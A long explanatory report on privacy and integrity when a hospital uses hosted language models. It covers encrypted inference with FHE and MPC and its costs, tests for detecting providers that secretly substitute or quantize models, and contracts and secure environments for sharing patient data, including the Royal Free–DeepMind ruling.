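To decrypt 52,075, the hospital divides by 1001, gets a remainder of 23 and reads the last digit. Without the noise, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of 1001, and anyone who collected a few could find the key as their common factor.

The server can add and multiply these numbers without knowing the key. Their sum is 89,144, and dividing it by the key leaves a remainder of 55, whose last digit is 3 + 2 = 5. Their product leaves a remainder of 736, whose last digit is 3 × 2 = 6, but the noise has grown from 20 and 30 to 730. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the digit and noise together come to 736 × 23 = 16,928, which is larger than the key. The remainder is then 912, so the hospital reads 2 when the last digit should be 8.

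The server has to reset the noise before this happens. In the standard method, called bootstrapping, the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same message with less noise, and the server never sees the message.

The FHE language models described below use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of decimal numbers into each encrypted object and computes with them approximately. Each object can go through only a limited number of multiplications before it needs bootstrapping, an operation that makes more multiplications possible. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps for one pass of Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, over a 128-token prompt. One bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. At that rate, the bootstraps would account for about 85 of the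 241 seconds the whole pass took on that GPU.

### Why softmax is expensive

Language models are transformers, which alternate large matrix products with non-linear steps. One such step, softmax, turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Some steps in a model multiply matrices. Others, called activation functions, change each number according to a fixed curve. In ordinary inference, the matrix products are nearly all of the work. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 encrypted-inference systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and explain that cryptography reverses this.

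A matrix product uses only additions and multiplications, which both methods support, and most of these operations are independent. If the weights are public, the companies running MPC can multiply their shares by them without exchanging messages. If the weights are secret too, the companies can mask whole matrices at once. Multiplying a 128 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 one takes 2.1 billion multiplications, but the companies reveal only one masked number for each entry of the two matrices, about 17 million in all, in a single round.

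Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and neither method offers these directly. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, replaced e^x, for x between −14 and 0, with

(1 + x/32)^32

This takes five squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. At x = −1 it gives 0.362, while the true value is 0.368. For the activation function GeLU, two polynomials approximate the curved middle part and straight lines approximate the ends. The companies then have to find out which part applies without learning the number, which takes three comparisons. Comparisons are slow because a company can't tell the size of the secret number from its share, so the companies have to work through the number's binary digits together.

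Under CKKS, designers usually replace each non-linear function with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial and therefore more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, measured the ranges on ordinary text and widened them by a factor of 1.2 for safety. A polynomial can be badly wrong outside its range, so a hospital should test such a system on its own letters, which are full of abbreviations and drug names.

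Fan and colleagues also found an apparent exception to the rule about non-linear steps. When they adapted the data layout of an earlier system, THOR, to Llama-3-8B, matrix products took 75.6% of the time in the layer they measured, but most of that time was spent converting the model's weights into a form that encrypted arithmetic can use. The multiplications in the matrix products took 3.8 seconds in total, less than the 4.8 seconds for softmax alone. Their own system, Themis, reuses the converted weights and cut the full run from 1,652 seconds to 366. Jayashankar and colleagues instead convert all the weights in advance. The converted weights would fill 112 terabytes, but the team compressed them to just under one terabyte.

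### Language models so far

In 2022, the largest language model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters. In 2023, PUMA ran a model with seven billion by splitting both the prompt and the weights into shares held by three servers. SIGMA, published in 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion. It uses GPUs and function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares keys that let two servers evaluate comparisons with little communication between them. In BumbleBee, published in 2025, the customer and the provider run the protocol without a third party.

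FHE systems started with smaller models. THOR ran BERT-Base, an older model that classifies text but does not write it, on a single GPU. In 2026, Cerium, by Jayashankar and colleagues, and Themis made it possible to run Llama-3-8B with FHE.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Llama-7B, 8 tokens in, 1 out | Three servers with 128 threads each | 200 s | 1.8 GB | 10,000 |
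| SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion parameters, one pass | GPUs, two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 1,000–2,000 |
| BumbleBee | Llama-7B, one token | Ordinary processors, two parties | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 40,000 |
| THOR | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One A100 GPU | 602 s | Encrypted input and output, plus reusable keys | 67,000 |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 366 s | As for THOR | 12,000 |
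| Cerium | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One B200 GPU | 241 s | As for THOR | 12,000 |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Eight B200 GPUs | 43 s | As for THOR | 2,000 |

For the FHE systems, the table calculates slowdowns relative to Jayashankar and colleagues' measurements of the same model running unencrypted on one GPU of the same type. For the MPC systems, it uses the 0.02 seconds that plain Llama-3-8B took on a B200, so those slowdowns are rough. Cerium's eight-GPU slowdown is understated because the plain run used only one GPU. The encrypted run used about 17,000 times as much total GPU time.

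The server needs the reusable keys for operations such as bootstrapping. These keys typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes, so sending them could take several minutes even on a fast connection, but the hospital has to upload them only once.

Published speeds are hard to compare. Among the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one in which the models, security assumptions and performance measurements were all similar enough. For example, the published results for NEXUS, another FHE system, imply 52 seconds per token, but only when it processes 32 requests together. A single request would take about 28 minutes. Jayashankar and colleagues also point out that NEXUS's total is an estimate, calculated by summing the times of separate parts. It is therefore reassuring that Themis and Cerium, which different teams built, take almost the same time on one H100, at 366 and 370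 seconds.

MPC has also improved, but more slowly. Ma and colleagues report that FuseFSS runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on BERT and GPT-style models, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. FHE requires far more computation than MPC, but GPUs have made up for much of the difference. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, BOLT, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on a fast local network. Cerium, which uses FHE, takes 28 seconds on one B200 GPU and 8.8 seconds on eight.

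None of these systems is fast enough for discharge summaries. Cerium takes 43 seconds to read a prompt of about 100 words and produce the first token. If every token took that long, a 300-token summary would take 3.6 hours. Reusing earlier results should make later tokens faster, but a real letter is several times longer than the test prompt. With SIGMA, 300 passes through a 13-billion-parameter model would take over three hours and use up about 126 terabytes of single-use keys.

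Larger models are further from practical use. Das and colleagues note that the largest model run under conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while leading models have passed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about two minutes and 1.4 terabytes of keys per token with SIGMA's method, and over two hours per token with BumbleBee's. These projections go well beyond anything measured, and the study stopped collecting systems in July 2026, before Themis appeared. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the time for cryptographic inference at hundreds of seconds per token and chose trusted execution environments instead. SIGMA and the eight-GPU version of Cerium are faster than that, but not by enough to change the choice for a hospital that needs summaries during the working day.

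### What the hospital still has to trust

MPC replaces trust in one company with trust that several will not collude, and the number that must stay honest depends on the design. In the example with 42, all three companies had to pool their shares to learn the secret. In PUMA, each server holds two of the three shares. This makes multiplication more efficient, but it also lets any two servers together read everything. A hospital should therefore ask how many companies would have to collude to read its data.

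The software on the hospital's own computers matters just as much, because it handles the letter before any splitting or encryption. If that software is a web page supplied by the provider, the provider can later change the page so that it also sends the plain text. The hospital would do better to install a program that outsiders have reviewed and to control when it updates. The hospital also has to guard its FHE key, since anyone who steals the key can decrypt every letter and summary they have copied.

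Basic FHE does not guarantee correct answers. In the toy scheme, a server that adds 1 to 52,075 turns the encrypted 3 into an encrypted 4 without knowing either number. Real schemes allow the same kind of change, because computing on encrypted data means changing it. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle show that the server did the agreed computation, but this requires a lot of extra computation.

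Some designs do not protect the weights. In Themis, the server holds the weights in readable form, so the design protects a customer from the provider but does not help a developer that distrusts its host. PUMA splits both the weights and the prompt. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 49 protect both.

Some faster schemes avoid heavy cryptography by shuffling the numbers inside the model or by running its first layers on the customer's computer. Das and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 that recovered weights despite the shuffling and reconstructed inputs from the intermediate numbers customers send. A provider that advertises private inference at nearly normal speed should therefore have to explain exactly what the server receives.

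### Guarding against parties that cheat

Most of these systems assume that everyone follows the protocol. Das and colleagues counted 55 that protect only against honest-but-curious parties, four that protect against malicious ones, and three whose protection was unclear. In the multiplication example, a company that reported a false difference would make the product wrong, and nobody would notice.

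Protocols that protect against malicious parties attach a tag to every secret, equal to the secret multiplied by a key α, which the companies also hold only in shares. If α is 9, the tag for 42 is 9 × 42 = 378, or 75 modulo 101. A company that adds 1 to its share changes the secret to 43, whose correct tag is 84. To avoid detection, it would also have to add 9 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know α and has about a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the chance is negligible.

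Computers work fastest modulo a power of two, but simple tags can fail to detect cheating there. For example, modulo 16, adding 8 to a secret changes its tag by 8α, which is 0 whenever α is even, so cheating would go undetected half the time. Wang and colleagues, whose image-recognition protocol relies on an honest-but-curious helper, prevent this by carrying extra digits in every share.

The companies have to compute on the tags as well as the values, and they also need to be sure that the prepared triples are correct. Wang and colleagues estimate that systems designed for cases where all but one party may be malicious are about ten times less efficient than systems under weaker assumptions. A tenfold increase would turn PUMA's 200 seconds into more than half an hour. Wang and colleagues' helper recovers part of the lost efficiency.

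A protocol that detects cheating may also fail to produce an answer. SPDZ, a widely used protocol of this kind, stops when a check fails, so any one company can block the result as often as it likes. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that identifies the cheat and carries on. It also stores each server's shares in encrypted form. When a server cheats, an honest-but-curious third party releases the key to that server's shares so that the others can continue without it. At least two servers must be honest, because a single remaining server would hold everyone's shares and could read the input. The protocol is slightly slower than SPDZ, and the tests covered only linear models and a small neural network.

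### What is practical now

Cryptography is practical today for small computations on very sensitive data. Sums and simple statistics across several organisations are feasible because they need few multiplications. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues mention early industrial uses of MPC at Meta and Google. Small image classifiers are also feasible. Jayashankar and colleagues classified a tiny encrypted image in under half a second on one GPU, with the same accuracy as without encryption.

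Encrypted models can classify short texts if nobody is waiting for the result. One B200 could run BERT-Base on 1,000 encrypted notes of about 100 words in just under eight hours, at 28 seconds per note. A hospital might use such a model overnight to flag notes that mention a fall. Encrypted BERT-Base matched the unencrypted model's 69.3% accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. There is less evidence for encrypted Llama-3-8B. The prompt limit ruled out standard language-model benchmarks, so the team checked it with multiple-choice questions instead.

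The choice between MPC and FHE depends mostly on the network and on who is available to take part. Das and colleagues suggest MPC when the parties have fast local links, and FHE when connections are slow or the server can process many requests together. FHE is also the simpler choice for a hospital that can't find two or three companies it trusts to stay independent.

When a model writes discharge summaries, hardware isolation slows it by less than 10%, while computing on encrypted data makes it thousands of times slower. If the hospital can't accept the risk that someone tampers with a server in the provider's building, it should run a model on its own machines rather than wait for encrypted inference to become fast enough.

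## Checking that the provider ran the right model

Most of the encrypted systems rely on the server to do the agreed computation, and so do ordinary customers. If a hospital pays for summaries from a 31-billion-parameter model, the provider could use a much smaller model for some of them, and no single summary would look odd because both models write fluent English. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much to run, using it for one summary in ten cuts the provider's computing costs by 8%. The provider could also run the right model with its weights stored in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves three-quarters of the memory and usually makes the model somewhat worse.

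### One name, many services

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, began comparing providers of the same open model in August 2026. It ran the official weights on its own machines as a reference and gave each provider the same questions. On a test of tool use, in which the model calls other programs, some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. On hard scientific questions, the worst providers of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

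Most of these gaps can be explained without dishonesty. Some providers cap the length of answers, which cuts the model off before it has finished reasoning, and others mishandle the format of tool calls. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes differences between the developer's own service and other providers as "widespread" and attributes many of the reported problems to wrong settings. Serving software can also affect a model's results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs running identical weights and found that one seven-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 percentage points higher on a mathematics test with the best program than with the worst.

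4-bit weights don't prove that a provider has degraded a model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the reference copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 store much of the model in a 4-bit format because their developers released them that way. Price is also a weak clue among established providers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most listed prices for popular open models were within 5% of the developer's own, while speed varied much more.

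The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell access, mostly to closed models, without disclosing their source. They used LLMmap, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, the model that did well in the London study of discharge summaries, behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score within two points of each other on a test of graduate-level science, so a customer who checked with that test would not have noticed the substitution.

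A match with the right model doesn't guarantee the same quality. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

### Testing the text alone

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints whose real models they knew, and found that it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing, which compares a sample of answers with a sample from the official model, wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. The substitutes in these tests answered every request, and a provider that diverts only one request in ten is much harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also cites research in which identifying models by asking them questions failed to detect quantized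 copies.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. It requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, so it works for open models. The copy reads each returned answer and calculates how surprising it finds every token. A token that the model considered 90% likely has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and one that it considered 0.1% likely has a surprisal of 6.9. The test compares the total with what the model would expect of its own writing:

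z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is a token's surprisal, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of surprisal at that point under the claimed model. A z above 3 means the answer would be very unusual for that model.

Honest providers can also produce surprising text, for example by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A higher temperature affects the whole batch of answers, whereas using a different model for some requests affects only those answers. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch looks most normal, then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than honest settings produce. In the experiments, the threshold was five to eight answers in 200.

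The chance of an alarm when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers depended heavily on the substitute:

| Model on sale | Model used for 10% of answers | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
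| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

An audit took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor and cost less than 16 cents in fees, whereas Kimi's full set of benchmarks takes about 15 hours on 16 processors. Mei and colleagues adapted earlier statistical tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, but those tests never detected the 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues work for a company and were testing their own method, but they also measured its false alarms on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest. The highest rate was 6.9%, and most were well below 1%.

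With a false alarm rate of 6.9% per audit, a hospital that ran an independent audit every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone. It should also ask the provider whether it adds hidden instructions to prompts. One provider that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, though it may well have been running the right model. Providers that openly used 4-bit weights, however, nearly always passed audits on short answers.

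Asking more questions helps only if some of the answers reveal the substitute. The arithmetic is the same as for planted secrets, so a 95% chance of catching the provider takes roughly 3/(ρq) questions, where ρ is the share of requests that go to the substitute and q is the chance that one of its answers reveals it. If q = 20%, the hospital needs about 150 questions when the provider diverts 10% of requests and about 1,500 when it diverts 1%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that q for 4-bit copies depends on the model and the question. Like the test letters with planted secrets, the questions should look like ordinary work.

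### Why honest machines disagree

A stricter check would repeat the computation and compare the results, but two machines can produce different text from the same weights and prompt even if the provider is honest. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

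A graphics processor splits each long sum among many small units. The split differs between chips and can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of customers' requests the server is handling together. Different splits can produce slightly different totals. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later word. The hospital could therefore get one summary at a busy hour and a different one at night.

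He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the main operations so that the order of each sum no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

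Widely used serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, have since added similar modes. The checker can demand an exact match if it uses the same chips, software and settings as the provider. On different equipment, it still has to accept small differences. These modes also slow the provider's service, and few customers are likely to pay for the lost speed.

### Recomputing tokens

A checker with a copy of the weights can run the model on the prompt and the finished summary to test, token by token, whether the model would have written that summary. The model can process the whole summary in one pass, which is much faster than writing it. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but the provider and the checker can agree on a seed, the number that determines the random choices.

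Suppose that, with the agreed random numbers included, the copy scores "daily" 5.00, "nightly" 4.99 and "weekly" 3.20. An honest provider might return "nightly" because of rounding, but "weekly" would be strong evidence that something was wrong. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used this method to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of one discharge summary. The provider has to use the agreed seed but doesn't have to compute anything extra.

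The checker has to decide how large a difference in scores to tolerate, and a dishonest provider can exploit that tolerance. If the checker accepts any word within 0.1 of the top score, the provider can choose either "daily" or "nightly" whenever their scores are that close at the top. An altered model also passes the check if the alteration shifts scores no more than switching to a different chip would.

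### Fingerprints of activations

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between the prompt and the answer, contain more evidence of which model ran than the answer's words do, because two models may both write "daily" after very different calculations. Several methods therefore require the provider to return some activations, or a short fingerprint of them, with each answer.

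SVIP, from 2024, trains a small checking model to recognise the right model's activations, and uses a secret to stop the provider from forging them. SVIP reports wrongly rejecting under 5% of honest answers and accepting under 3% of answers from each substitute model tested. TOPLOC, from 2025, compresses the largest activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the record for a 300-token summary takes about 2.6 kilobytes. A checker who has the model's weights recomputes the activations and compares them within a tolerance. TOPLOC made no errors in its designers' tests, which covered changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. A variant of DiFR fingerprints activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization.

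These methods are far more sensitive than tests of the model's text output, but a customer can't use them without the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that hosted services generally don't give customers access to activations or records of the computation.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and the provider attaches a proof to each answer. The proof relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, one can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

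Cr = A(Br)

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes 50 million. If r is drawn from a large enough range of numbers, a wrong C has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems for language models use related random checks, with further cryptography to hide the weights and cover steps such as softmax.

Because the proof uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, the chance of accepting a false proof is negligible and the provider has no tolerance to exploit. The provider must first convert the model to that arithmetic, so the proof covers the converted version.

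The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take 75 hours.

### Rechecking parts of the run

Jin and colleagues propose a cheaper method, AFTUNE, which also keeps the weights secret:

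1. The provider publishes a hash of the original model.
2. It divides the model into blocks of a few layers each. During a run, it stores the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
3. The customer later chooses some blocks at random.
4. A TEE at the provider recomputes only those blocks and compares the results with the stored numbers.

The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose, so it can't cheat first and prepare an honest record later. Replacing the whole model changes every block, which makes it easier to find than a change to a single block. If the provider swapped the model for 5% of letters, checking one block from each of 100 random letters would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%.

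AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a customer's data. If a provider skips a quarter of the training steps the hospital paid for, checking 5% of the blocks detects this 87% of the time. Random checks are less effective at finding malicious training examples. When 10% of the examples were malicious, checking a random 20% of the blocks had a 36% chance of finding them, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enter the model had a 98% chance.

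Recording slowed fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%, depending on the size of the blocks. It also took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. For the 4,442 cases in the Swiss hospital's project, that would be roughly 390 to 660 gigabytes per pass through the data.

The tolerance is a serious weakness when AFTUNE checks inference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding differences between honest runs were often as large as the changes to the activations that an attacker would need to alter the answer, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and fixed the problem. But most of Artificial Analysis' reference copies use 8-bit or 4-bit weights, so a provider might need four to eight times as much memory to offer this protection. Jin and colleagues argue that an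 attacker would rarely have time to work out the right changes during a live request. An attacker would have much longer if a hospital sent its letters for overnight processing.

### How attestation compares

Attestation identifies the software, and sometimes the weights, without testing the model's output. Earlier audits found systems that passed the check while running the wrong model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including measurements of the model, input and output in the signed evidence. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, this added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. A hash also distinguishes a 4-bit model file from a 16-bit one with certainty, while tests of the output text often fail to tell them apart.

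| Check | What the provider has to do | Can the weights stay secret from the checker? | Main way to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of text | Nothing | Usually not | Use a close relative of the model, or divert few requests |
| Recomputed tokens | Use an agreed seed | No | Stay within the tolerance |
| Activation fingerprints | Return a fingerprint with each answer | Usually not | Stay within the tolerance |
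| Zero-knowledge proof | Compute a proof | Yes | Exploit a flaw in the proof software |
| AFTUNE | Store activations and run a TEE | Yes | Change few blocks, stay within the tolerance or break the TEE |
| Attestation | Run the model in a TEE | Yes | Break the TEE |

An attested server can still give poor answers if its software cuts them short or has a bug, and a few hundred test questions may reveal that. Testing the model's text output also still works when someone has stolen an attestation key. A hospital that uses an open model can therefore combine attestation with output tests at little cost. Most of the other checks depend on the provider's help. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to oversee running models and finds that most already have some commercial basis, but are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates.

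None of these checks keeps the letters secret, because a provider can run the right model and still copy every prompt. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the hospital, but the provider still sees the letters. Some checks also create new copies. If the hospital hires an outside firm to recompute its summaries, that firm has to see the letters, so the hospital should use invented ones. AFTUNE requires the provider to store activations, which conflicts with a zero data retention agreement because someone might be able to reconstruct the text from them.

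## Deciding who may receive a dataset, and on what terms

A hospital that sends letters to a provider one at a time can stop whenever it likes, but it loses that control when it hands over a whole dataset. Suppose a firm offers to adapt a model to the hospital's way of writing and asks for 4,442 past cases, the number the Swiss hospital used for its own training. Once the firm has the cases, it can copy them, combine them with other data, train models on them and pass them on, and the hospital will probably see none of this.

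Training is especially hard to undo. A model learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The firm computes the gradient from a few examples, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the model fits those examples better. The small number η sets the size of the step. If a patient later objects, the firm can't just subtract the step that used that patient's letter, because it computed every later gradient from weights the letter had already changed. The only certain remedy is to train again without the letter. Faster methods are meant to remove one example's influence from a finished model, but it is hard to prove that none remains.

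### The Five Safes

Statistical offices faced this problem long before AI companies did, because researchers wanted detailed census and tax records. Many of these offices now use the *Five Safes* framework, which dates from 2003 and divides the decision into five questions. The right-hand column below lists evidence the hospital could ask for.

| | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? | A written purpose, with a reason for every field requested |
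| Safe people | Can the users be trusted to use the data appropriately? | A list of everyone with access, their training records, and a separate login for each |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal who somebody is? | A count of patients with a unique combination of age, sex, area and so on |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access limit misuse and mistakes? | A demonstration that users can't copy records out |
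| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | A log of every released file and who checked it |

*Using the Five Safes* explains that the five have to be safe in combination, so a project doesn't need to score highly on every one, and it compares three common arrangements. Anyone can download a public file, so all the protection has to be in the data. If researchers download a file under licence, the owner can set conditions, but it still has to remove a good deal of detail because it has to assume that some people will be careless. In a secure research environment, where users can analyse records but not take them away, the data can be very detailed because the other controls are strong. The firm that wants its own copy of the letters should therefore expect less detail than one willing to work inside the hospital.

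The framework doesn't determine how much protection is enough, so two hospitals could answer all five questions honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same firm.

### What an agreement can forbid

A data use agreement is a contract that sets out what a recipient may do with a dataset. It covers recipients outside the data processing agreement, which applies to a company that acts only on the hospital's instructions. For the letters, it should name the permitted purpose and the people with access, forbid attempts to identify patients or link the letters to other datasets, and set a deletion date. US health privacy rules require an agreement with several of these terms before a hospital shares a "limited data set", which leaves out names but keeps dates and towns.

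The agreement should also limit onward transfer, which means passing the data to anyone else. If the firm uses a cloud company or hires contractors to label examples, each of them is another recipient. The hospital can require that it consent in writing to each one and that each accept the same terms.

The contract needs a separate clause for trained models. If it only requires the firm to delete "the data", the firm can delete the letters and keep a model that has memorised parts of them. The hospital should settle in advance who owns the model, who may use it, and whether the firm must destroy it when the project ends.

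These terms restrain a company that wants to keep its promises or fears a lawsuit. But a copy on a private laptop leaves no trace the hospital could find, so whoever makes one is about as unlikely to be caught as a provider that secretly copies prompts.

### Why removing names is not enough

Hospitals often remove names, addresses and patient numbers before they share records, but the remaining details can still single people out. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found from 2000 census data that sex, postal code and full date of birth uniquely identified about 63% of Americans. Latanya Sweeney's earlier and better-known estimate was 87%.

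A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Suppose a hospital serves 400,000 people, spread evenly over 20 postal districts and 80 years of birth. Sex, district and year of birth divide them into 2 × 20 × 80 = 3,200 groups of 125 people. Using the exact date of birth instead of the year splits each group 365 ways, which leaves an average of 0.34 people per combination. The chance that a given person's combination is unique is therefore about e^(−0.34), or 71%.

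To put a name to a record, someone needs another source with the same details, such as a voter list or a social media post about an operation. Discharge letters make this easy because they contain admission dates, diagnoses and free text. A letter about a bus driver who broke a hip on holiday may identify the patient to every colleague at the depot. The hospital can replace dates with months and ages with ranges, but this makes the data less useful.

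### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, and used the records to test whether the app was safe.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust hadn't adequately told patients about the testing, and they would not have expected it. The trust also hadn't shown that a safety test needed so many records. The regulator required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit, but did not fine it.

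The ruling was against the hospital, because DeepMind was acting as its processor. It did not depend on a leak or on DeepMind misusing the records. In Five Safes terms, the failures were in the project and the data, and better security at DeepMind would not have fixed either. One patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all the patients, and in December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim.

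### Bringing the code to the data

In a secure research environment, approved users work on the data owner's system and can take away only results that have passed a check. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* describes one such environment, the Secure Lab, which trains and authorises researchers and screens their outputs. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* applies the same framework to a system for English health records. Users write their programs against made-up data, and the system runs those programs on the real records without showing users the records.

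In the output check, a checker looks for results that reveal something about a person. Suppose one table shows that 12 patients on a ward had HIV, and another shows 11 after leaving out everyone over 90. Neither table reveals anyone's diagnosis alone, but anyone who knows the ward's only patient over 90 can compare the two and learn that this patient had HIV. The checker therefore has to compare each new table with earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate.

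AI training makes this check much harder, because a person can read a table but can't tell what a model contains by reading its weights. The 4,442 letters, at 3,000 characters each, come to about 13 megabytes. A seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much, so a dishonest firm could hide all the letters in it. The hospital's safest choice is to let the firm train inside the environment and keep the finished model there. If the model has to leave, differential privacy can limit what it reveals about any one patient, provided the hospital controls the training program.

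Commercial clean rooms, which look similar but serve a different purpose, let companies run agreed queries on their combined data without handing each other the records. Amazon, Google and Snowflake are among the companies that sell them. For example, a retailer and a broadcaster can count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. Some clean rooms suppress results about small groups.

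| | Secure research environment | Commercial clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Research in the public interest | Advertising and business analysis |
| Who sets the rules | The data owner or a public body | The participating companies |
| Who approves users | A committee or the data owner | The companies themselves |
| Check on results | Often a trained person | Usually automatic rules |

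Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that data clean rooms don't protect privacy automatically and that much depends on how companies configure them. If a firm invites a hospital to use one, the hospital should find out who can change the rules and whether a query can ever return individual rows.

### Half a million volunteers for sale

UK Biobank gives researchers around the world access to health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed to say that someone was offering UK Biobank data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings. According to heise's *UK Biobank health data offered on Alibaba*, the British data minister told parliament that at least one appeared to include data on every volunteer. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

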